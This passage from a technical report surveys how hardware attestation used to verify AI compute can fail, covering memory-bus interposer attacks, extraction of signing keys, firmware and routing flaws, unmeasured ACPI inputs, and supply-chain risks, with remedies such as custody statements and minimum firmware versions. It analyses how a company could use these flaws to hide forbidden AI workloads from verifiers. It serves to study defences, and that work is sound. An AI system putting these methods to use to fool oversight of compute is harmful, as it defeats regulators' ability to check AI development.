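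Installation and security were further behind. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status report in which Amodo rated tap installation, physical security and the security of the audit computers as "not on track". Attack tests of the repeated computations had not started.

Lucid, a verification start-up, is preparing its own attack tests on two servers with 16 H100 GPUs in total. The research institute that hosts the servers will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. These tests will not settle whether the gateway works, because Lucid's system relies partly on trusted execution and records measurements of network traffic instead of hashing the contents.

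## Whether a chip can keep its signing key from the person who holds it

Attested network cards and trusted execution depend on a device's signing key never leaving the device. In verification, the prover owns the device and can work on it in private for as long as it likes. If the prover extracts the key, it can sign valid reports about software that never ran, whatever nonce the verifier sends.

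The damage from one stolen key depends on what the verifier checks. A cloud customer usually does not know which processor to expect, so an attacker could use one key to attest any number of unprotected machines. A regulator with a list of every processor in the cluster would notice if several servers reported the same chip number. The prover would then need a separate key for each server it wanted to lie about.

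### Three attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus, the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules, carries protected data in encrypted form. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how members of the same group then extended WireTap to newer machines. The cost of WireTap in the table comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

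| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in current servers |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
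| Result | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation key | Intel attestation key; on AMD, the signing key of a protected program |
| Design choice behind it | Deterministic encryption with no defence against redirected or replayed memory | Deterministic encryption | Deterministic encryption |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM also interferes with it, making two addresses point to the same memory location so that an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. Intel and AMD issued fixes for a similar attack in 2024, but Battering RAM's interposer evades them by redirecting addresses only after the server has passed its start-up checks. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers called the attacks complementary because theirs mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

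KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a state could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace, which is what a covert adversary needs.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

With deterministic encryption, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel (2026) describes the method as a codebook in a technical paper on its memory protection. The method protects well against somebody who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who takes the modules, but poorly against somebody who watches the memory change.

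Suppose a program writes either "open" or "closed" at a fixed address, and the two words appear on the bus as 7F3A and C21D. An observer cannot decrypt them, but once the observer learns from some other event that 7F3A means "open", they can read every later value at that address.

A signing key can leak in the same way. To sign a message, the processor works through the secret key a few bits at a time and uses each group to choose an entry from a small table in memory. An observer who can recognise the encrypted entries sees which ones the processor chooses, and so learns the bits. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. Programmers often write signing code so that its running time reveals nothing about the key, but this does not hide the table entries.

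Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack by mixing a changing value into the encryption, so the same data looked different after each write. However, it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped the changing value when it extended SGX to servers with up to a terabyte. The choice looks deliberate, because Intel's engineers specified stronger protection for traffic between processors in the same machines. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) recommends encrypting that traffic with a counter and an integrity check to stop eavesdropping, tampering and replay.

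Software can partly compensate for these weaknesses. A program can add a new random value each time it writes sensitive data, although Intel notes that this takes extra storage. Adding the random value only once does not help much, because it makes the codebook larger but leaves it usable. Recent Intel processors also have a mode that checks memory integrity. According to Intel, it adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not stop an attacker from reading the bus or replaying old data.

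### Keys from fully updated machines

The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate", the best result Intel's appraisal can give, so an appraisal service could not have told them from safe machines. With an extracted key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel's checking software gave its highest trust level to a report with nonsensical measurements. The researchers also used a GPU report from another computer to pass off unprotected GPU work as protected.

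Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. The researchers therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The low cost was also new. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They compare its price with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, for which they cite *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. In that 2020 attack, Lee, Jung and colleagues observed the unencrypted addresses on the bus to learn how a program used its memory.

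The lower price makes little difference to a state or a large AI company. Even the old estimate was less than half the price of one eight-GPU server, which costs about $375,000 at $12 million for a 256-GPU unit. But a hobbyist could now carry out an attack that once seemed to need a specialist laboratory, and buying the parts would not attract attention.

TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual employee's post, and three minutes according to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. If the company with 10,000 accelerators wanted to hide forbidden work on 1,000 of them, it would need keys from 125 servers, and extracting them would take about 31 hours at 15 minutes each. Requiring a separate key for every server therefore slows the prover down only slightly.

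AMD's attestation key is harder to reach from the bus because the Secure Processor signs the reports, not a program in main memory. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues instead took a key from ordinary signing software inside a protected virtual machine. Stealing a key this way would be enough to defeat the workload certificates described earlier, because the prover could present a genuine AMD report and sign false records with the serving program's key.

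### The root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan

A software-only attack has since extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation key from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Earlier researchers had obtained the same secret by disturbing the processor's power supply. Shen and Qin did not need to open the server, but they did need full control of its host software and the ability to reinstall firmware, for example through the baseboard management controller.

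Their result undermines AMD's method for restoring trust after a flaw. AMD gives each firmware release a security version number v between 0 and 255. The chip's fuses contain a root seed, R, which only the permanent start-up code should be able to read. That code hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware the result:

T(v) = R hashed 255 − v times

The processor derives its signing key from T(v), a secret R hashed a number of times that depends on the firmware version v. Version 3 receives R hashed 252 times, and version 4 receives R hashed 251 times. If a flaw leaks T(3), an attacker can hash it again to get T(2), but cannot reverse the hash to get T(4). AMD can therefore fix the flaw in version 4, and verifiers can reject reports signed with the version 3 key. AMD's Milan processors repeat a similar process for three layers of firmware.

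The protection fails if somebody obtains R, because R gives the keys for every version, including versions that AMD has not released yet. The DICE scheme on network cards has the same weakness if somebody obtains S₀. Shen and Qin obtained R by combining two design mistakes.

The first mistake let an attacker run their own code on the Secure Processor, in an attack called MilanLaunchy. AMD signed the encrypted form of some old firmware rather than the decrypted form that the processor runs. An attacker could therefore interfere with the decryption and turn validly signed firmware into different instructions. Later generations of the processor also check a hash of the decrypted firmware. MilanLaunchy alone would have done limited damage, because the attacker's code runs with the lowest version number and receives only the key for that version.

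The second mistake, which gives BadFuse its name, is that the chip stops firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. In one, the attacker makes the chip accept firmware that the attacker has signed. That firmware can claim version 255 and so receive R itself. In the other, the attacker changes the fuses and works out their original contents from how the chip's key changes.

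AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first attack a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that BadFuse needed no action because it depended on MilanLaunchy. This answer seems weak because Milan's permanent start-up code still accepts the old firmware. An owner could reinstall that firmware, extract the seed and return to the current version. The owner could then forge reports that named the current version, and a verifier that required up-to-date firmware would accept them.

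Refusing all Milan processors is probably the safest policy for a verifier. Inspecting individual chips might also help, since both methods permanently change fuses and a laboratory could perhaps find the change. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan and did not show that later AMD processors have the same weakness in their fuses.

None of these attacks targeted a DPU. Chuang and colleagues' method would apply to a network card only if the card used its key in memory that an attacker could observe and encrypted that memory in a similar way. The Milan attack is more broadly relevant because BlueField's keys also derive from a secret that only the first start-up code is supposed to read. Those keys are safe only if the circuits protecting the secret have no comparable flaw. A prover could buy spare cards and experiment on them to look for one.

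### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both responded to the memory-bus attacks by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) pointed out that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigation.

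The vendors have sometimes mitigated attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD called it out of scope too, but released firmware in December 2025 to mitigate it, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. AMD cannot call Shen and Qin's attack on Milan out of scope, though, because it needs only hostile host software, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

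For a customer of a large cloud company, the vendors' reply is reasonable. An attack on the company's own servers would involve staff who could talk about it, and the company could lose most of its business if the attack were exposed. Under the deterrence formula for covert adversaries, even a 10% chance of exposure would deter the company unless the customer's data is worth more to it than a ninth of what it would lose.

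Some blockchain networks were more vulnerable because they let strangers join with any computer that could produce a valid report. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of one, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further checks on who could join or added them afterwards. These networks had relied on attestation from machines in unknown hands, much as a treaty would, and stopped once the attacks were public.

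A treaty between rival states is harder still, because the state under inspection may control the building and can punish a technician who talks. For such a treaty, "out of scope" means that current server processors are not enough on their own. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to understand how a machine is physically protected.

### Adding a statement of custody

An ordinary attestation report does not show where a processor is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual employee explains that anyone can run it on a TDX computer at home and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Nobody can repair the memory encryption in processors already sold, so several groups have proposed adding a signed statement about who controls the machine.

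*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a method that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) certified by the cloud company. The protected virtual machine includes the TPM's key in its own report, and the verifier checks that the TPM and the processor recorded the same start-up. This prevents a prover from combining a report from a machine outside the data centre with a TPM inside it. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud and proved its security in a formal model. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record enough about software loaded after launch to allow the same comparison.

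Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that is compiling a register of processors and their locations. It plans three levels of evidence: human witnesses, DCEA and continuous monitoring. Only the first level was operating when the Ritual employee wrote the post. It requires somebody to check each processor in person, which would be slow for a large cluster.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that links a machine's identifier to a named owner. The verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. Intel has published open-source tools for creating and checking these statements. A statement lasts five years by default, and the format has no way to cancel it early. An owner that sells a server should therefore reset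 it first, which gives it a new identifier. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods for owners that can renew the statements regularly.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to processors from several vendors. An organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. The organisation can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In tests on TDX, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

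| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | What it assumes about the building |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud company | The company protects its servers and will not risk its reputation by attacking them |
| Proof of Cloud alliance, first level | Human witnesses | The machine stays protected after the witnesses leave |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or somebody who signs for it | The named owner keeps attackers away from the machine |
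| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | Attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines |

None of these schemes makes a key harder to extract. Each one lets the verifier know whose guards protect the machine, which is useful to a cloud customer who trusts those guards. A regulator gains very little from a statement signed by the prover, since it already knows the prover has the machines. Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

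The schemes would be more useful if the regulator, or an inspectorate acting for several states, signed the statements. For the company's 1,250 servers, the process might look like this:

1. Inspectors open each server, check it for interposers and record the processor's number.
2. They supervise a reset that gives the machine a new identity, in case somebody has already stolen the old key. Intel offers such a reset, but AMD cannot replace the seed in a Milan chip's fuses.
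3. They sign a certificate for the machine and seal the server or its rack.
4. Cameras, guards or surprise inspections check that the seals stay intact. If one breaks, the inspectorate revokes the certificate.

This could work, because a prover has to open the server to fit an interposer. But it requires much the same control over the building as Cankaya's network taps, so the verifier would no longer avoid physical inspection. It also does not protect against software-only attacks like the one on Milan.

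A guarded cloud data centre is also exposed to the government of the country it is in. The Ritual employee cites US national security letters, which the government uses to demand records and which can forbid the recipient from revealing the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The employee's post suggests that such a letter could force a chipmaker to hand over signing keys. The employee concedes that this is speculation, but a rival state would probably assume it is true.

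### Signature algorithms that age

A prover could also forge reports without stealing a key if somebody broke the signature algorithm. This would be worse than a stolen key, which usually affects one chip. An attacker might be able to forge the manufacturer's root signature on certificates for any number of chips that don't exist, without access to any hardware.

Most device identities now depend on elliptic-curve signatures. BlueField cards use the curve P-384, and AMD's attestation key is also an elliptic-curve key. TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from an elliptic-curve calculation. Intel's ownership statements, which are supposed to make up for the loss of such keys, also use P-384. AMD signs its firmware with RSA, an older method. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and the newer US post-quantum standards are designed to resist one.

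A website can change its signature algorithm with a software update, but attestation hardware is slower to change because some of the code that checks signatures is in read-only memory. If that code accepts only an old algorithm, the owner has to replace the chip. The keys that sign reports may be easier to change, since new firmware could derive a key for a different algorithm from the secret already in the device. The manufacturer would then have to certify the new key, and a remote device can prove it is genuine only by signing with the old one. The change therefore has to happen while the old signatures are still secure, or inspectors have to visit each machine.

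A verifier that expects to need its records for many years can reduce the risk by collecting them promptly. If the signature algorithm is later broken, a prover that kept the signed logs itself could write a new history with valid signatures. A verifier that received a hash of each record at the time could still detect the change, as long as the hash function remains secure.

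## Whether firmware that passes attestation is safe

Suppose that no key has leaked and every signature is genuine. A measurement that matches its reference value then shows that the device loaded the expected code. A prover could still control such a device in four ways:

- Flaws in approved code: the firmware is genuine, but a mistake in it lets an attacker take over.
- Unmeasured inputs: the device acts on data that the hash does not cover.
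- Changes after start-up: the device loads the approved code, and the host then interferes with the hardware underneath it.
- Malicious code with a valid signature: the attacker has a signing key or a way around the signature check.

### Flaws in approved code

A modern network card runs a lot of software, some of which has serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField cards with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A server can divide a card into "virtual functions" and give each one to a different virtual machine. A user of one virtual function could write outside the memory meant for it and might be able to run code on the card.

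Code that an attacker injects after start-up does not change the hashes, so a BlueField card could return eleven matching measurements while reporting false traffic counts. The injected code might also reach the signing key, depending on how well the card separates its security controller from its network firmware. A prover could start the attack easily because it can give itself a virtual machine. The fix is new firmware with a new hash, after which the verifier can reject the old hash.

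Checking that another flaw, CVE-2026-65094, has been repaired is harder. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* describes a mistake in BlueField-3's Virtio-Net component that lets an attacker write to memory locations of their choice. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65094* (2026) reports that a user of an ordinary virtual machine can trigger it with a crafted message. NVIDIA released patches on 28 July 2026 (AhnLab, *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products*, 2026). But Virtio-Net runs on the card's own operating system, which none of the eleven measurements covers, so the verifier cannot tell whether the prover installed the patch. The agreed operating system for the signed traffic log described earlier could leave out Virtio-Net. Removing programs is probably safer than patching them on a card that only has to keep records.

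The systems that administer the cards have flaws too. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of one in BlueField's management interface that lets a local attacker change the card's configuration without proper authorisation. In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers. The worst, a login credential written into the program, had a severity score of 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). Taking over a management system might let an intruder install old firmware, a step the attack on EPYC Milan's root seed also requires, but it does not let them forge a card's signature.

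Mistakes in the software that signs the evidence are more serious. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists flaws in the sample code that manufacturers use to build TPMs. One flaw lets a privileged attacker falsify attestation keys by measuring how long the TPM takes to decrypt data. NVIDIA's switches rely on TPMs, and so does DCEA, the method for showing that a machine is in a cloud company's data centre. A verifier would have to ask each TPM's maker whether it had used the affected code.

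### Inputs that nobody measured

When a virtual machine starts, the host passes it a set of tables that describe its hardware. The tables follow ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface), a standard that nearly all servers use. Some contain small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the virtual machine's own kernel runs.

This did not matter when the host could already read and change everything in its virtual machines. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that it now gives a hostile host a way into a protected one. The paper's AML program rewrote the kernel's memory and ran arbitrary code on both Linux and Windows. Memory encryption did not stop the attack, because the kernel made the changes from inside the protected area. Attestation did not reveal it either, because the launch hash did not cover the tables.

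BadAML would defeat the workload certificate described earlier. The company could alter its serving program after the processor had measured it, and the altered program could then sign the hash of the tested weights alongside answers from a different model. The launch hash, AMD's certificates and the program's signature would all be correct.

Contrast, a program for running confidential services, was vulnerable to BadAML injection on AMD SEV-SNP, including in the version that uses GPUs. It was safe on Intel TDX because its start-up firmware there measures the ACPI tables, according to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*. TDX does not guarantee this measurement everywhere. In Google Cloud, the tables arrive through an unmeasured interface and Google publishes no signed reference values for them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of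 permissionless TEEs*.

Measuring the tables helps only if somebody knows what they should contain, and Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables that come from an untrusted host. They prefer a sandbox that lets AML access unencrypted memory, which it needs to communicate with devices, but not the encrypted memory that holds the kernel and programs. The Linux version took 396 lines of code. In tests on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, the sandbox stopped the attack and normal AML programs still worked. Each AML memory access took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are rare and mostly happen at start-up.

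The sandbox works well with attestation because it is part of the virtual machine's kernel. A typical launch hash covers it, so the host cannot remove it without changing that hash. Adoption has been slow. The attack became public in 2024, but CraftedSignal's *BadAML Injection Allows Arbitrary Code Execution in Confidential VMs* (2026) covers an advisory from March 2026. A month later, Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) proposed a similar guard for the standard Linux kernel.

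### Changes the host makes to the hardware

AMD's server processors consist of several small chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request on this network goes to main memory or to a device. AMD's Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports, uses the same network. The host's software sets some of the routing rules, even though AMD tells customers not to trust that software.

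Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, exploited this through the server's start-up firmware (UEFI or BIOS), which an operator can replace because SEV-SNP does not check it. The routing rules for memory are write-protected, but the researchers could change the rules for devices, which the network applies first. This let them divert the Secure Processor's writes while it was setting up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. Because the writes never reached the table, the hypervisor could bypass the protection the table should have provided.

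With that control, the researchers switched on debug mode in a running virtual machine. In debug mode, the hypervisor can have the Secure Processor decrypt or rewrite the machine's memory. The verifier would not notice, because the host could switch debug mode on after the machine had sent its report with debugging off. The company could use debug mode to read the private key that signs its workload certificates. The researchers also forged attestation reports.

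In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) reached the same result with a different method. A hypervisor can ask the Secure Processor to perform certain operations on memory, and it can also choose the addresses of some internal parts of the chip. The researchers gave one of those parts the same address as a page of memory. When they requested an operation on that page, the Secure Processor wrote to the chip's controls instead. The write succeeded where the hypervisor's own attempts had failed because the Secure Processor has the highest privileges on the chip. They used such writes to disable the check that keeps outside devices away from protected memory. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded.

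In *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the routing stays the same but the Secure Processor works with old data. Processors keep recently used data in caches, and normally every part of the chip gets the newest copy. The hypervisor controls a setting that makes the Secure Processor bypass the caches. The Secure Processor may then read an outdated value from memory, and cached data may later overwrite what it writes. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the Secure Processor's record of a virtual machine, including whether debugging is allowed. AMD notes in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that the attack depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate, so timing does not seem to be much of an obstacle.

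None of these attacks requires physical access, and AMD issued fixes for all three. Fabricked worked because the Secure Processor did not check that the routing settings were locked.

*Mior* (2026) describes another attack, made public in November 2026, that diverts the Secure Processor's writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass although important protections are missing. The flaw is separate from Fabricked's. The researchers believe the Secure Processor reads back what it writes, so they used a graphics card, which could return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that they switched on debugging in all 1,000 attempts on one current processor. In a separate test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose reports then described the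 harmless software.

More attacks of this kind seem likely. Dozens of components share the network's configuration, and *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that nobody can fully test or formally verify how they interact. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), broke SEV-SNP on all three generations of processors that support it.

Staleus does not apply to Intel's processors, which have a different design. The lack of a similar attack on Intel's internal network is weak evidence that the network is safe. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine it too but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented.

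### Malicious code that passes a signature check

Malicious code with a valid signature gets past secure boot, but attestation may still catch it because its hash differs from the reference value. It will go undetected if the verifier accepts anything the vendor has signed, or if whoever signed the code also publishes the reference values. It can also go undetected if it runs early enough to do the measuring itself.

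Signing keys sometimes leak. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models relied on test keys for UEFI secure boot. American Megatrends, which supplied the keys, had marked them as untrustworthy, but manufacturers shipped them anyway, and the private half of one had appeared in a public code repository. Anybody who had it could approve their own start-up software on the affected machines. A firmware update can replace such a key, but some leaked keys can't be replaced. In 2023, criminals published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's earliest firmware against a hash of the manufacturer's key. That hash is stored in the chip's fuses, which nobody can change after production.

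An attacker may not need the vendor's signing key if the signature check is weak. Google's researchers found they could load their own microcode on AMD processors because AMD had built its signature check around a key from a published example. Microcode is the lowest level of a processor's software and determines how it carries out instructions. In a demonstration, the researchers made the instruction for generating random numbers always return 4. A serving program that relied on that instruction alone would create a signing key that others could guess. AMD fixed the check with new microcode, and a protected virtual machine can use attestation to confirm that the fix is active.

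In 2025, Binarly found a different mistake in Supermicro's server management controllers. The firmware file itself listed the sections that the controller should hash. An attacker could change the list so that the controller checked an untouched copy of the original code and then ran something else. Supermicro had already repaired one version of this flaw, but Binarly found a way around the repair.

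Cisco had a similar problem in 2019 with its Trust Anchor module, which checked the start-up software of many routers and switches. The module was an FPGA that loaded its circuit design from a memory chip, and Red Balloon Security showed that an attacker with full control of the device could rewrite that design and disable the check. Cisco warned that most repairs required reprogramming the part on site, and that a failed attempt could ruin the device. FPGA-based network taps would need protection against the same attack.

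### Flaws in the protocols that carry the evidence

Even if the firmware is sound, an attacker might exploit the protocol that carries its measurements. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) examines version 1.2 of SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's cards and GPUs use for attestation. It models all of SPDM's modes together in Tamarin, the program that TNIC's designers used to check their network card.

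Two devices can open an SPDM session using certificates or a secret they already share. Researchers using the Tamarin prover found that an attacker could combine steps from the two modes and completely break authentication in the shared-secret mode. Analyzing each mode separately would have missed this. The researchers carried out the attack on DMTF's reference software, and DMTF rated it critical. They proved the corrected protocol secure in their model, and both the software and the standard now include their fix. BlueField-3's attestation does not look vulnerable, because none of the eight requests it supports opens a session. The flaw is more relevant to GPUs and other devices that do.

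In December 2025, Intel engineers disclosed three flaws in IDE, the standard for encrypting the link between a processor and a GPU. The flaws could sometimes let the receiving device accept packets in the wrong order or use old data. They received low severity scores because an attacker needs access to the link, but a prover has that access. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the standard, published a correction for manufacturers to apply. The flaws have probably had little effect on AI clusters so far, because protected GPUs still mostly use the older bounce buffers instead of IDE.

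### What the defenders can do

Defenders of attestation argue that even if firmware has flaws, a verifier can at least find out which machines have the repairs. AMD's advisory on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), gives a minimum firmware version for each processor family. An EPYC 9004 must report SNP firmware version 0x1C (28 in decimal), and a verifier can reject any lower number. A prover running old firmware cannot fake the number unless it has extracted the chip's root seed. The same method works for microcode. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed how a host could corrupt a protected machine's stack pointer, which tracks where a program keeps its working data. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the microcode versions to require.

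Some repairs have no published minimum firmware version. AMD (2026) removed the minimum versions from its BreakFAST advisory on 24 September 2026, and its Staleus advisory lists none. The BreakFAST and Fabricked repairs arrived in the same firmware packages, so the Fabricked minimum may be a rough but unconfirmed guide to the BreakFAST minimum. A repair can also be incomplete. *SKYFALL* exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025, and recovers a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine.

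| Remedy | Flaws in approved code | Unmeasured inputs | Changes after start-up | Malicious signed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum version numbers | Exclude known flaws | Help if the repair is in measured code | Help if the repair raises a reported number | Exclude firmware with a weak signature check |
| Revocation | Excludes known bad releases | No help | No help | Works once somebody discovers the leak, unless the key is permanent |
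| Reproducible builds | Make outside review more useful | No help | No help | Expose code that differs from the published source |
| Public logs of firmware | Show which releases need review | No help | No help | Expose secret releases |
| Small verified cores | Remove many flaws | Help if the core refuses unmeasured inputs | Help only if the proof covers the hardware settings | No help if the attacker can replace the core |

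Minimum versions and revocation address rollback, in which a prover reinstalls genuine firmware with a known flaw. Rollback counters like BlueField-3's also help, but an owner may find a way around them, so the verifier should still check the version.

With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get the same hash that the device reports. Cloud companies do not yet make this possible. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that Google signs its virtual-machine firmware but does not publish the source. Microsoft publishes the source of the equivalent layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running program was built from it. Giersfeld and colleagues report that AMD has published the Secure Processor's SEV-SNP firmware for one generation.

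A public log makes it harder for a vendor to give one customer a special malicious release. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that nobody can quietly edit, and the verifier accepts only hashes on the list. The usual design arranges the hashes in a tree, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a release is in a log of a million. A vendor can still publish bad code, but the log leaves evidence that others can examine.

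Small cores such as TNIC's leave less room for flaws and are far easier to formally verify than a whole operating system. But a proof depends on its assumptions about the hardware. A correct proof of the Secure Processor's firmware would not have stopped the Fabricked attack if it assumed that the firmware's writes always reach memory.

### How long repairs take

A minimum version is useful only if honest provers can get the new firmware, which often takes months. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025. AMD sent fixes to server manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December, but did not publish its advisory until 14 April 2026. A verifier that relied on public advisories would not have known to require the fix until about eight months after the report.

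Security advisories for network cards can also be delayed. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covered the BlueField configuration flaw on 2 September 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) followed 177 days later, on 26 February. A management-interface flaw described in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) was public by 29 December, and Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) followed 64 days later. Dell does not distribute BlueField-3 updates for either flaw and refers customers to NVIDIA, so the owner of one server may need to follow advisories from several suppliers.

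Installing an update is quicker. If the company with 1,250 servers took 25 offline at a time and each batch took two hours, it would finish in 100 hours, or just over four days. Some repairs also require action inside each virtual machine. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, for three recent flaws in AMD processors, Google Cloud told customers to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their machines.

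The verifier therefore has to choose how long to accept old firmware after a security advisory. If it rejects the firmware on the day of the advisory, an honest prover may fail attestation because its server manufacturer has no update yet. A six-month grace period would give a dishonest prover that long to use a published attack. Earlier warning would help, but a chipmaker would then have to tell a foreign inspectorate about unrepaired flaws in servers around the world, and its own government might object.

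AMD's list of repairs for Mior includes Secure Processor firmware dated 12 August 2026. But in mid-November, when the attack was already public, The Hacker News reported that server manufacturers would not receive the full platform firmware until December.

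## Whether rival states can trust the same chip

A rival state might reject a chip's signature even if the chip kept its key secret and ran flawless firmware. Every certificate chain ends at a root key that belongs to the vendor. The verifier must therefore trust the vendor, the factories that make its chips and any government that can give them orders. As *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes, current trusted execution environments assume that the manufacturer is honest.

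Governments have relied on a dishonest manufacturer before. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. The agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the buyers' messages, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. Attestation would not have helped the buyers, because the machines were genuine and worked as Crypto AG had approved.

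An honest vendor can still mislead a verifier, because a state with access to the supply chain can alter a chip without the vendor's knowledge before the vendor certifies it.

### From design to delivery

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), Trojans are more of a risk in the early stages of design and manufacturing than once a chip is in use. But opportunities for sabotage continue until delivery. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a TEE chip along the way.

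- **Design.** Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) covers attacks through design software, its plug-ins and the designers' network. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that hackers had spent more than two years inside the network of the chipmaker NXP and stolen chip designs. Nobody has shown that they changed any.
- **Bought-in circuit blocks.** Chipmakers license many ready-made circuits from other companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes an industry expert who sees little transparency about the security of these blocks. A chipmaker that cannot inspect a block cannot tell a verifier what is in it.
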